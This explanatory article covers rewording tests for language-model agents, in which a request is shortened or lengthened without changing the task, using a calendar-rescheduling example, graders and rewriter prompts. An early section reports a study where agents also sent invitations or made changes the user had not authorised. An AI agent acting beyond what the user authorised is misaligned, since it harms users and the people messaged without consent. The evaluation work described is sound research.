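# Rewriting user requests to be shorter or longer as a robustness test for language-model agents

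## What a rewording test measures

A rewording test checks whether a language-model agent does the same job when a user asks for it in different words. The tester takes a request with a known right result, has a language model rewrite it, runs the agent on each version and compares how often the runs succeed. Length is one of the simplest things to vary. If two people ask for the same calendar change, one in eight words and the other in eighty, they want the same result. An agent that succeeds for only one of them has a weakness that a benchmark with a single wording of each request will not reveal.

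### One run, from request to final state

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, which are functions in other programs, such as a calendar or a mail server. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which contains the function's name and the values to pass to it. The software around the model runs the call and returns the result as text. The model then either makes another call or ends with a message to the user.

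Take a request of 22 words:

> Please move my Thursday 3 pm call with Dana to Friday morning. Keep it at 45 minutes, and don't notify anyone else.

Suppose the calendar has a 45-minute call on Thursday at 3 pm, with Dana and a colleague, Lee, on the guest list, and Friday morning is free except for a meeting from 9 to 10. The agent first lists Thursday's events and gets the call's identifier and guest list. It then lists Friday's events and finds the 9 am meeting. Next, it calls the calendar's update function with the identifier, a new start time of Friday at 10:30, a duration of 45 minutes and a setting that sends the notice only to Dana. The function returns a confirmation, and the agent tells the user that the call is now on Friday at 10:30.

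That closing message usually has little effect on the score. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

A benchmark is a collection of tasks that testers can run in this way repeatedly. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) defines a task as four things: a description in ordinary language, an initial state, a set of tools, and a verifier that checks the states before and after the run and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The verifier is the grader, though in other benchmarks a person or a second language model grades the run. A rewording test replaces the description and leaves the initial state, the tools and the grader unchanged.

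*WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark of this kind for office work, with 690 tasks, 26 tools and five databases, including a calendar and a mailbox. Its grader compares the databases after the run with the correct final state. Any path to that state counts, even if the agent gets a project board's name wrong, reads the error message and tries again. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of customer-service conversations, also checks the final database, and for some tasks it checks the agent's messages for particular strings, such as an amount of money.

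For the Dana request, a grader has to check that the call begins in a free slot on Friday morning and lasts 45 minutes, that the Thursday entry is gone, and that no one but Dana has received a message. The request doesn't specify whether Dana should get a notice. The last condition is easy to forget because the calendar can look right even when the agent has messaged someone else. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) covers similar cases. In one, a user asks the agent to move a review to 11 am, and the agent also sends unrequested invitations to outside partners. The paper's grader reports separately whether a run reached the goal and whether it stayed within what the user had authorised. Across eleven models and 156 tasks with clear requests, 60 of the 1,477 runs that reached the goal (4.1%) also made a change the user had not authorised. The paper's headline figure is 12.8%, but that includes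 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks with no goal conditions, on which every run reaches the goal by default.

### The same task in fewer and in more words

Here is the Dana request with one sound shortened version and one sound lengthened version.

| Version | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Please move my Thursday 3 pm call with Dana to Friday morning. Keep it at 45 minutes, and don't notify anyone else. | 22 |
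| Shortened | Move Thursday's 3 pm Dana call to Friday morning, 45 minutes, notifying nobody else. | 14 |
| Lengthened | Hi, I have a call with Dana in my calendar for Thursday at 3 pm, and I'd like you to move it to Friday morning instead, please. The length should stay at 45 minutes. Please also make sure that nobody else gets a notification about the change. | 47 |

All three versions of the request identify the same event, allow the same range of new times, fix the same duration and forbid the same messages. The shortened version leaves out only polite wording and some grammar, and the lengthened version adds a greeting and some connecting words but no fact that would help the agent find the event or choose a slot. A grader written for the original can therefore judge runs on all three.

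### Testing a relation when the right answer is hard to state

Software testers used this kind of comparison long before language models existed. An ordinary software test needs an oracle, a way to tell whether an output is right. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed a method for programs that have none. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that a path is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x. So the tester swaps the two points and runs the program again. If the distances differ, the program has a fault, even though the tester still does not know the true distance.

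Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such a rule as Rᵢ ⇒ Rₒ, meaning that if two inputs stand in the relation Rᵢ, their outputs must stand in the relation Rₒ. In the network example, Rᵢ is "same network, ends swapped" and Rₒ is "same distance". For a rewording test, Rᵢ is task preservation, which holds when exactly the same outcomes count as success for both requests, and Rₒ is that the agent does equally well on both. Gupta adapts the rule to agents by comparing end states instead of texts. The agent may therefore make different tool calls, word its reply differently, or even put the Dana call at 10:00 after one wording and at 10:30 after another, since both times satisfy the user.

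A rewording test can show a fault in the agent only if the rewrite keeps the task the same. Chen and colleagues point out that swapping the two ends of a route doesn't test a program's correctness in a network with one-way links, because the distances in each direction can differ even when the program is correct. Likewise, an agent can correctly produce different results when a rewrite alters the task.

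Unlike the shortest-path program, agent benchmarks already have a grader for the original request. The relation extends that grader to every sound rewrite. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) says the method's main economic attraction is that a tester can define a relation once and then generate an almost unlimited number of test cases from it. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many language-model tasks have no single correct answer, which makes conventional tests ineffective or very expensive, and includes autonomous agents among the systems suited to the method.

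The grader also shows whether a stable agent is succeeding, because an agent that fails on every wording satisfies the relation perfectly. De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, gave seven models 19 science problems in several wordings and measured how closely each solution resembled a reference solution. The most stable model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, kept nearly the same score in 79.6% of cases, but its score averaged only 0.514. Hermes-4-70B averaged 0.667 and kept nearly the same score in 50.7% of cases. Resemblance to a reference is only a rough measure of correctness, and these models solved written problems without tools, so the ranking is weak evidence about calendar agents. But it shows why a tester should report success rates next to any measure of stability.

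### From sentiment classifiers to agents

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied the method to language software in *Beyond Accuracy*, calling their version CheckList and crediting metamorphic testing as the inspiration. Their invariance tests alter a text in a way that should not change the model's answer. For instance, replacing San Jose with Denver in a tweet about an airline should not change whether a program classifies the tweet as positive or negative. One commercial sentiment classifier failed 20.8% of these location swaps.

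Unlike a sentiment classifier, which does one fixed job, later models take their task from a written instruction, so researchers began to vary the instruction too. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks with thousands of paraphrased instructions, for about 6.5 million test instances in all. The wording changed both the scores and which model came out ahead. On 21 of the 25 tasks in their main analysis, different instructions produced statistically significant differences in performance. In *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) sorted rewordings into 26 linguistic types and tried them on 120 tasks. Some rewordings improved performance. Because a reworded instruction may also be longer, they checked whether the extra length explained the gains and found that the gains did not depend on it.

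For agents, rewording tests now compare actions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes prompt robustness among twelve measures of reliability, and gives the example of a customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Rabanser and colleagues generate five paraphrases of each task, divide the agent's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the originals, and cap the ratio at 1. The cap suits a measure of how much rewording hurts accuracy, but it hides any case in which rewording helps. This matters for tests of length because a longer version may raise accuracy by adding a hint.

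De Zarzà and colleagues treat changes in length as a separate category. Their expansion adds context or definitions that the solution does not need, and their contraction removes everything unnecessary for the solution.

### Why vary the length

People's requests vary in length. The same user may type a few words on a phone and dictate a rambling paragraph an hour later. Requests in a benchmark tend to share a style, because a small group of people wrote them or they come from one kind of source. *RealSWE* (2026) compared requests that programmers had typed to coding agents with the problem statements in two well-known coding benchmarks. It found that the real requests were mostly sparse, while the benchmark statements were mostly formal and rich in information. It concludes that such benchmarks probably overestimate how well models do in practice.

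That comparison mixes two differences, though, because real short requests are often underspecified, meaning they leave out information the agent needs and cannot find itself. "Move my call with Dana" is a different and vaguer request as well as a shorter one, and the best response may be a question. A good shortened version removes words but keeps the task, so it tests more narrowly whether the agent can handle terse writing when all the necessary information is there. Even then, the new version differs from the original in phrasing as well as length, so careful testers add a same-length paraphrase for comparison.

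### Four explanations for a drop

Suppose the agent succeeds on the original Dana request but fails on the shortened version. Testers call this a flip. It has four possible causes: a fragile agent, a changed task, a rigid grader or chance. The score is the same whatever the cause.

The test is meant to find fragility, as when an agent handles the same instructions worse because they are in fewer words. For example, it might miss "45 minutes" in the shortened request and create a new half-hour event on Friday.

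If a rewrite changes the task, the resulting failure is the rewrite's fault, not the agent's. Suppose the rewriting model produces "Move Thursday's 3 pm Dana call to Friday morning, 45 minutes", which leaves out the ban on notifying others. An agent that lets the calendar send its usual update to Dana and Lee has followed the instructions it received, but the original's grader still fails it. Rewriting models make enough such errors to matter. When Mizrahi and colleagues checked their machine-made paraphrases by hand, they accepted 90% for one benchmark and about 84% for another. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is now old, and current models may well do better, but a few bad rewrites in a hundred are enough to look like a small effect of length.

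A rigid grader rejects outcomes that the user would accept. WorkBench avoids this problem by giving every task a single correct outcome; one of its requests asks for a meeting "at the earliest free time tomorrow". The Dana request has many correct outcomes. If the grader accepts only 10:00, an agent that picks 10:30 fails. When rewording the request changes which acceptable slot the agent picks, this grading error can look like an effect of wording. Anthropic describes a similar defect in coding tasks, where the task doesn't specify where to save a script but the tests check only one location. Faulty graders are not rare. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench* because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous specifications.

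A tester often cannot tell at a glance whether the rewrite or the comparison of outputs caused a false alarm. Terragni reports a manual check of 937 apparent failures from metamorphic tests of language models, in which about 62% were real faults. The rest were false alarms, and the sources Terragni lists include rewrites that changed the meaning and outputs that differed but were both acceptable.

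Even when the rewrite and the grader are both sound, results can differ by chance, because an agent can succeed and fail on the identical request. Suppose an agent succeeds 75% of the time on a task however the user words it. With one run per version, the probability that exactly one of the two runs succeeds is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 37.5%. In a benchmark full of such tasks, the outcome would flip on more than a third of them even though wording had no effect. About half of those flips would be from failure on the original to success on the rewrite, so the average would barely change, but someone who looked only at the rewrite's failures could mistake chance for an effect of wording. Repeating the original request shows how large this variation is. De Zarzà and colleagues include an "identity" version, the unchanged problem, for this purpose.

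However, repeated runs can't correct for a rewrite that changes the task. A hundred runs on the rewrite that omitted the ban on notifications would only measure more precisely how the agent does on a different request. The tester therefore has to decide what a rewrite must keep before running anything.

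## What a shorter or longer request must keep

A rewrite must not change which outcomes count as success. For a request q and a fixed initial state of the calendar, mailbox and so on, let A(q) be the set of final states that would satisfy a user who wrote q. A rewrite q′ preserves the task if A(q′) = A(q).

A tester can count the acceptable final states for the Dana request. Suppose Friday morning runs from 9 to noon and events start on the quarter hour. The 9 to 10 meeting leaves six possible start times for a 45-minute call, from 10:00 to 11:15. The request leaves open whether Dana gets a notice, so there are 6 × 2 = 12 acceptable final states. In all 12, the Thursday entry is gone, Lee has received nothing and the rest of the calendar is unchanged. Sent messages are part of the final state because the agent can't take them back.

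### Why shortening and lengthening go wrong differently

Each condition in a request rules out some final states, and A(q) is the set of states that remain. Deleting a condition can't remove states from this set, so A(q) ⊆ A(q′). For example, if a shortened version drops the ban on notifying others, states in which Lee also gets a notice become acceptable, and the set grows from 12 states to 24. Adding a condition can't add states, so A(q′) ⊆ A(q). If a lengthened version adds "at 10:30", only two of the original 12 states remain.

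If the original request's grader is reused, these errors affect the scores differently. When the shortened request drops the ban, half of the states that satisfy it fail the grader, so the agent can look fragile. When the longer request adds "at 10:30", an agent that complies passes, but so does one that ignores the new time and picks 11:00, so the error may not show up in the scores. A tester who inspects only the runs that flipped from success to failure is likely to find the bad shortenings and miss the bad lengthenings.

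Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, deliberately blurred or removed the goal, the context or the constraints in 48 tasks, but graded agents against the full original requests. With full requests, agents completed the work in 77.0% of runs and did so within the constraints in 76.5%. With the constraints missing, they still completed it in 77.5%, but none of the 2,880 runs did so within the original constraints. This result overstates the effect of simply omitting the constraints, though. In the paper's meeting-scheduling example, the altered request also encouraged the agent to use any readiness or validation material that seemed useful, which the original request had prohibited.

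The subset rule holds for conditions on the final state, but not for a filter that determines what a result must contain. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that removes information from benchmark requests. In one example, a request for all users aged 18 to 34 becomes a request for all users. If any user is outside that age range, the correct answer to one request is wrong for the other.

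A rewrite can also drop some conditions while adding others. *Beyond Training* (2025) turns template tasks into requests that sound like real users. One original request is for a pillow on the shopping site Taobao, from a domestic brand and at the lowest price. The rewrite adds memory foam, beige, a budget of about 100 yuan and next-day delivery, but it changes "lowest price" to "affordable" and makes the domestic brand only a preference. The cheapest domestic pillow may well be neither beige nor memory foam. The paper describes this rewriting as preserving the core intent. The rewriting model also had summaries of the user's profile, which may explain some of the additions, but they would still be faults in a rewording test.

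### Same meaning, same outcomes or same difficulty

People may call two requests equivalent by any of three standards. "Same meaning" requires every sentence in each request to have a counterpart in the other. "Same outcomes" requires that A(q′) = A(q). "Same difficulty" requires the same outcomes and also that the rewrite leave the agent as much to find out and work out as the original did.

Preserving exact meaning is a poor standard for changes of length, since a sound shortened version may leave out a fact that the agent doesn't need. A rewrite can also seem to meet this standard when it doesn't. Rabanser and colleagues state that all variations in their protocol preserve exact meaning. In one of their examples, an airline customer would like to depart after 11 AM and has three checked bags. One rewrite, from a stronger setting than the one used for their main results, has "nothing before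 11 AM please". Another has only a preference for not leaving very early. If the last free seat is on a 10:30 flight, the original customer might take it, but the "nothing before 11" customer would not. The "nothing before 11" rewrite also mentions three bags but omits that they are checked, which matters to an agent filling in a booking.

A rewrite can keep the outcomes and still change the difficulty. Another of Rabanser and colleagues' original requests asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. One rewrite begins "hey so the eiffel tower is in france right?" and then asks about Paris. The answer is the same, if we ignore the change from "most recent" census data to "recent", but the agent no longer has to identify the country and its capital. The rewrite has 19 words and the original has 25, so shortening a request can make the task easier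 too.

Longer versions more often make a task easier by spelling out the steps. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) did this deliberately for agents that operate programs through the screen. One original request is to create three named tracks in a given order in the audio editor Audacity and save the project. The longer version adds which menu creates a track, how to rename it and which keys save the file. Both versions have the same target state and grader. Over 176 such tasks, the hints cut GPT-5.4's average time from 397 to 315 seconds but barely changed its rate of full success, which went from 59.7% to 60.2%, a difference of about one task.

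Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *How GUI Agents Fail*, build the same contrast into a benchmark of 169 phone tasks. Each task has a concise instruction that gives the goal and necessary constraints, and a detailed one that follows a single verified path step by step. They intend the two versions to differ in difficulty because they want to separate trouble with planning from trouble with carrying out a plan. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) uses a model to turn detailed walkthroughs into short requests. The model is instructed to keep every detail the user cares about and remove setup phrases and obvious intermediate steps. Shortening a request this way can make the task harder even if A(q) stays the same.

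A shorter or longer request must at least ask for the same outcomes as the original, because otherwise the original's grader judges the wrong task. It should also be equally difficult, but this standard can't be applied literally. If an agent struggles with terse writing, the terse version is harder for that agent, and the test should detect this. A workable standard is that both requests supply the same help, such as tool names, steps and intermediate results. Any remaining difference in difficulty then comes from the wording.

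### How published tests define equivalence

Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Style*, rewrote questions for systems that search a collection of documents before answering. They count a rewrite as consistent if a human annotator would assign the same reference (gold) answer to both versions. This criterion is close to A(q′) = A(q) for questions with exactly one right answer, but it is weaker when the rewrite allows answers that the original doesn't. For example, one original asks in what form animals store complex carbohydrates, and its politer rewrite asks how animals store them. "As glycogen" answers both, but "in the liver and muscles" is a fair answer only to the rewrite.

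De Zarzà and colleagues require that "any correct solution to p remains correct for p′, and vice versa", so both problems must have the same set of correct solutions, A(p) = A(p′). Their definitions of expansion and contraction are looser because they depend only on what information the solution needs, and unnecessary information can still help. For example, expansion could add a hint, such as a definition that a good solver already knows. For an agent, what counts as necessary also depends on what its tools can find, a complication that written science problems don't have.

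Gupta compares the end states of the agent's runs using a rule called an action metamorphic relation, which assumes that the changed description still specifies the same task. Some of Gupta's changes can break this assumption. Replacing a date with "tomorrow" preserves the task only if the simulated date is the day before the original date, and inserting a correction partway through preserves it only if the user ends up with the original value.

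### Listing what a request contains

Before asking a model to rewrite a request, a tester can list its contents under seven headings: goal, objects, values, constraints, prohibitions, output format and background. Pu and colleagues use four broader categories (goal, constraint, input and context). Prohibitions should have their own heading because a finished job can look right even when the rewritten request omitted them.

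The tester then marks each item as necessary, recoverable or redundant. An item is necessary if the agent can't work it out from the rest of the request and its surroundings, recoverable if the agent can find it with its tools, and redundant if the request conveys the same thing without it. Pu and colleagues have a model make a similar judgment by scoring each detail from 0 to 1 on guessability and criticality. Guessability is 0 for a detail the agent must be told, such as the name of an output file; 0.5 for one it could discover, such as an input file it would see by listing a folder; and 1 for an obvious default. Criticality measures the damage if the agent uses a wrong value. Multiplying criticality by (1 − guessability) gives a priority for removal. A required output filename scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, and an equally critical input filename scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Pu and colleagues use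 high scores to choose which details to delete, but a tester rewording a request can use them to identify what a shortened version must keep.

For the Dana request, assuming that the calendar holds only one call with Dana and only one event on Thursday at 3 pm, the list looks like this:

| Heading | Content | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Move an existing call | Necessary | The calendar doesn't show what the user wants changed |
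| Object | With Dana | Recoverable | The day and time identify the call |
| Object | Thursday, 3 pm | Recoverable | Dana's name identifies the call |
| Value | Friday morning | Necessary | Only the user can supply the new time |
| Constraint | 45 minutes | Recoverable | The existing entry has this length, and moving a call normally keeps it |
| Prohibition | Notify nobody but Dana | Necessary | The calendar's usual update also goes to Lee |
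| Output format | None | | |
| Background | None | | |

"Please" is redundant. The marks on the two object rows depend on each other, because a rewrite can drop Dana's name or the day and time, but not both. So the tester has to mark the list again after each deletion.

The list should record values word for word, because replacing a value with vague wording can do more harm than deleting it. In an example from Pu and colleagues, a spreadsheet request gives an exact colour code for sky-blue header cells, and the vague version asks for "a specific shade of blue". They tested both kinds of change on requests from a simulated office, giving an agent three attempts at each. The agent succeeded at least once on 29.6% of the requests with deleted details and on 19.2% of those with vague wording. They suggest that an agent may notice when a detail is missing, but guess confidently and wrongly when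 it reads a phrase like "the file".

Reading the tool descriptions while marking also helps. In a sales-report task, Huang and colleagues removed the instruction that identified the authoritative data source, but a tool whose name contained "read primary data" still pointed to it.

### Three faulty versions of the Dana request

The first faulty version shortens the request to "Move the Dana call to Friday," which omits four items from the list. Omitting "Thursday, 3 pm" and "45 minutes" doesn't change which outcomes are acceptable, since the agent can get both from the calendar. But omitting "morning" allows any free slot on Friday afternoon, and omitting the prohibition allows a message to Lee. An agent that moves the call to 2 pm and sends the usual update has followed the shortened request but fails the test.

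Suppose a lengthened version asks for Friday morning, "ideally at 9". The user already has a meeting at 9, so the rewrite creates a conflict that wasn't in the original. If "ideally at 9" means as close to 9 as possible, the call should start at 10:00, and only two of the 12 acceptable states are still correct. An agent that picks 11:00 still passes the original's grader. An agent that books the call over the 9 am meeting fails, as does one that stops to ask whether it should move that meeting, if the test has no user to reply. An added preference can therefore also lower the score, by leading the agent to do something that the original would not have prompted.

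The last version adds a tool name: "Use the calendar's update function to move my Thursday 3 pm call with Dana", with the rest as before. All 12 acceptable states remain, so the rewrite preserves the task, but the tool name is a hint. Without it, an agent might delete the Thursday entry and create a new one on Friday, and in many calendars the deletion would send Lee a cancellation. If agents do better on this version, the tester learns that the tool name helps but learns little about the effect of length.

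### Details the agent could look up or ask about

Recoverable details are harder to decide on. Without "Thursday, 3 pm", the request still has the same 12 acceptable outcomes, but the agent has to search the whole calendar for Dana's name. If the calendar also held a Monday call with Dana, the shortened request would be underspecified. Whether a detail is recoverable therefore depends on both the request and the initial state, so a tester who reuses the request with a different calendar has to check again. For the main comparison, it is safer to keep recoverable details in every version. Removing them makes a useful separate test, but that test measures how well the agent searches as well as how well it handles a shorter request.

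To decide whether a detail can be removed from a request, a tester should check whether the files, records and tools determine it, regardless of which agent is being tested. Pu and colleagues instead classify removals by running agents. They call a removal benign if the agent always reaches the same successful end state, divergent if the results vary, and outcome-critical if every trial fails. That works for their purpose, which is to study when agents should ask for help. In a robustness test it would be circular, because the agent's failures are what the test is meant to explain. The labels also fit some agents better than others. On 31 coding requests labelled outcome-critical, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 45%, and GPT-5.2 on none.

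Unlike looking something up, asking the user works only if somebody answers. In a benchmark where nobody replies, an agent that asks a sensible question fails the task. Pu and colleagues let agents put questions to a simulated user who knew the removed details. On one set of tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 100% with the full requests, 47% with details removed, and 78% with details removed but questions allowed, so asking made up only part of the loss.

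An agent also has to notice that a detail is missing before it can ask for it. Huang and colleagues left their agents' questions unanswered, but estimated how often the agents would have succeeded with full answers by substituting results from runs with the complete request. Estimated success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. An agent can tell when it has no goal, but it has little reason to ask about the ban on notifying Lee if it has never seen it. A tester should therefore mark a detail that only the user can supply as necessary unless the test answers questions. Prohibitions should stay in every version even if the test answers questions.

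## Writing the shorter and longer versions with a model

Once a tester has listed what a request contains, a language model can write the shorter and longer versions. The tester still has to choose the tasks, decide which wording must stay the same, set the lengths, pick the rewriting model and write its prompt.

### Tasks, fixed wording and target lengths

A suitable task has a reliable grader, an initial state that the tester can restore before every run, and a request that can be shortened. Some benchmark requests are already too short. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) draws 199 tasks from five benchmarks, including one with the request "What day is it today?" Requests that spell out every step are also hard to use, because shortening them tends to remove guidance.

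The tester then divides the list of contents into exact strings and conditions. In the Dana request, the strings are "Dana", "Thursday", "3 pm", "Friday morning" and "45 minutes", and a program can check that all five appear in each rewrite. The ban on notifying others is a condition. It can be worded in several ways, so a program can't confirm it by matching strings.

Published lists of what a rewrite should keep unchanged vary with the kind of text. Zhou and colleagues keep locations, personal names, numbers, dates, other specific entities and technical terms. *Does Continual Imitation Learning Remain Grounded?* (2026), which tests robots, divides each instruction into an action, an object, a relation, a target and an attribute, and requires a paraphrase to keep all five. Neither list mentions prohibitions. In *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?*, Hristov (2026) had a model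 condense the notes that agents write to themselves while working, and required it to state the direction of every limit, such as "at most" or "at least". That rule would also help with requests, where changing "after 11" to "around 11" could change what the user is asking for.

Length targets can be shares of the original length or fixed word bands. Shares work better for requests, because a band of 20 to 30 words would double one request and halve another. These are workable targets:

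| Version | Share of original length | Dana request (22 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened | 50–70% | 11–15 words |
| Same-length paraphrase | 90–110% | 20–24 words |
| Lengthened | 180–220% | 40–48 words |

The gaps between the bands keep the versions clearly different in length. The fixed wording also sets a minimum length. The five strings in the Dana request total eight words, and "move" and "notify nobody else" bring the total to 12, so an 11-word version would have to omit something. If a request has no sound version within the band, the tester should leave it out of the comparison.

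Fixed length bands can suit texts of similar size. *Stress Testing Generalization* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lengthened the answer options of multiple-choice questions to at most 10 words, 10 to 20 words, or at least 20. Its prompts give these bands in words, but its main text gives them in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, which are often shorter than a word. Words are the better unit, since *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B counted words much better than tokens and also kept to word limits better. In *Length Value Model* (2026), commercial models missed exact token targets by 66% to 135% on average.

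### How well models hit a target length

Until recently, models were poor at writing to a target length. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave 26 models targets from 16 to 8,192 words. An output of exactly the right length scores 100, and a score of 60 corresponds to overshooting by about 26% or undershooting by about 10%. Twenty-three models averaged below 60 when the target was an exact length, though 19 averaged above 90 when it was a maximum. The averages include very long texts, on which models did worst, but eight models scored below 60 even at 128 words or fewer. Models also tended to overshoot short limits and underestimate how much they had written, so a program should count the words.

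The best current models can hit an exact length if a program reports how far off each draft is. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, gave models 480 writing tasks, each with an exact target between 10 and 500 words and three to five required words or phrases. After each failed draft, the model received the exact word count and a list of anything missing, and could revise up to eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 99.6% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5 on 99.0%, but Qwen3.7 Plus succeeded on only 43.0% and Qwen3 8B on 9.6%. Model size did not reliably predict success, since the small and older Llama 3.1 8B reached 79.4%. Keeping a rewrite within a range of lengths is easier than hitting an exact count. However, Jiang and colleagues did not measure whether the revised texts kept their meaning, and a rewrite can contain every required word and still change what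 the user requested.

Weaker models remain unreliable without such feedback. In *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters exceeded the requested length in 744 of 800 descriptions. Cutting the text off at the limit does not solve this, because it can remove an important clause. In the Dana request, it would first remove the ban on notifying others, which is at the end.

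Unlimited retries don't help much either. Jiang and colleagues found that failing models often repeated an earlier draft word for word, and that models that did so were much less likely to recover. Hristov allowed three drafts. If one was missing required values, he gave the model the original text, its last draft and a list of the values to restore.

### The rewriting model and its prompt

The rewriter should not be one of the agents under test, because an agent may follow its own phrasing more easily. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) uses Qwen3.6-35B to rewrite requests for a different model. Rabanser and colleagues use GPT-4o, which is not among their 15 agents, though the smaller GPT-4o mini is. Nobody has settled whether it matters that the rewriter and agent are from the same model family. Hristov suggests that models may handle text from their own family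 better, but did not test this. The same model should write all the versions, so that a difference between rewriters isn't mistaken for an effect of length.

Here is a complete prompt for shortening. A program fills in the parts in braces for each request.

> Rewrite the user's request below in fewer words. The new version must ask for exactly the same job. Any result that would satisfy the original must satisfy the new version, and any result that would fail the original must fail the new version.
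>
> Length: {minimum} to {maximum} words.
>
> Copy these words exactly: {strings}
>
> Keep the full meaning of these conditions: {conditions}
>
> Remove greetings, polite phrases, repetition and words that the grammar can do without. Do not remove or weaken any condition. A preference must stay a preference, and a requirement must stay a requirement. Where the original is vague or has two possible readings, leave it equally open. Do not correct the request, answer it or work out any part of it.
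>
> If you cannot reach this length without losing something, reply only with CANNOT SHORTEN. Otherwise, reply only with the new request.
>
> Request: {request}

The prompt for lengthening has the same frame but different rules about what may change.

> Rewrite the user's request below in more words. The new version must ask for exactly the same job. Any result that would satisfy the original must satisfy the new version, and any result that would fail the original must fail the new version.
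>
> Length: {minimum} to {maximum} words.
>
> Copy these words exactly: {strings}
>
> Keep the full meaning of these conditions: {conditions}
>
> Add only greetings, polite phrases, connecting words and fuller sentences. Do not add facts, reasons, examples, preferences, deadlines, steps, tool names or advice on how to do the job. Mention each condition once, without extra emphasis. A preference must stay a preference, and a requirement must stay a requirement. Where the original is vague or has two possible readings, leave it equally open. Do not correct the request, answer it or work out any part of it.
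>
> If you cannot reach this length without adding something, reply only with CANNOT LENGTHEN. Otherwise, reply only with the new request.
>
> Request: {request}

The option to give up matters because a model will otherwise drop a condition to reach 11 words. The second prompt forbids repeating a condition because an agent that reads the ban on notifications twice may take more care over it, so the repetition could act as a hint.

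The tester should enter conditions in the user's own words. Under the original wording of the Dana ban, the agent may notify Dana but doesn't have to. Summarising the ban as "notify only Dana" would make that notice mandatory and cut the acceptable final states from 12 to six.

A model asked to lengthen a text will usually add new facts unless it is told not to. Zhao and colleagues told GPT-4o to make answer options longer without hinting at the correct answer. In their illustration, "Paris" becomes "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine." The extra facts are harmless in a quiz option, but an agent might act on any fact added to a request. *AgentPerturb* (2026) deliberately inserts at least 300 words of unrelated tutorials or tool lists into an agent's planning notes. Such padding tests how well an agent ignores distractions rather than whether it can follow a wordy user.

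The rewriter also shouldn't receive descriptions of the agent's tools. In *Simulate to Generalize*, the model that shortens tasks receives the specifications of the functions each task needs, so that those functions can still complete the rewritten task. That is sensible for producing training tasks, but in a robustness test, tool names from the specifications could leak into the request.

### Several versions, saved before any run

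A single rewrite may contain an odd phrase, so testers usually generate several. Rabanser and colleagues make five per task, and *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* makes three per request template. Both raise the temperature, which controls how much a model varies its wording, to between 0.7 and 0.9. Zhao and colleagues set it to 0, which suits a study that needs only one version of each text.

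The tester then saves the rewrites with the model's exact name, the prompt and the settings, and gives every agent the same saved texts. A fixed random seed can't replace the saved copy because, as Hristov notes, hosted models can give different outputs even with identical seeds. The tester should also save the rewrites before the first agent run, because replacing one after seeing an agent fail on it partly chooses the result.

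### What published rewrites look like

Zhou and colleagues use the simplest protocol. They give GPT-5-mini one instruction, "Paraphrase the following user query while preserving its exact meaning and intent", and the list of things to leave unchanged. The prompt sets no length for requests, though the prompt for tool descriptions specifies a length within 20% of the original.

Rabanser and colleagues define four strengths of rewriting. The mild level swaps synonyms and changes formality, the medium level reorders information, and the strong level rewrites the request as casual speech. The "naturalistic" level, which they use for their main results, imitates hurried typing, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Some of the benchmark's conversations continue after the first message, with another model playing the user, so they also instruct that model to keep the same style. At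 the strong level, it speaks casually, with contractions and occasional filler words. A length test needs a similar instruction, or a terse first message may be followed by chatty answers. A simulated user who talks more may also reveal more, so the instruction should limit each answer to what the agent asked.

Their naturalistic prompt includes an instruction in capital letters to keep all the original information, but some of the techniques it suggests work against this. For example, hedging with "I think", as in "45 minutes, I think", turns a firm duration into one the agent might reasonably check.

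The two strong rewrites of the flight request that Rabanser and colleagues print change more than the departure time and the bags:

| Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers economy class | "Economy is fine" | "Keep it simple", economy class |
| Would like to leave after 11 AM | "nothing before 11 AM please" | Prefers not to leave very early; "after 11 works" |
| 3 checked bags | "a few bags with me", three in total | "checking 3 bags" |
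| No travel insurance | "skip any add-ons like insurance" | "Pass on the insurance" |
| 37 words | 59 words | 43 words |

In the first rewrite, bags "with me" could mean hand luggage, and "any add-ons" is broader than insurance, so an agent might decline paid baggage. The second rewrite keeps the details about bags and insurance but makes the preference for economy sound like a requirement.

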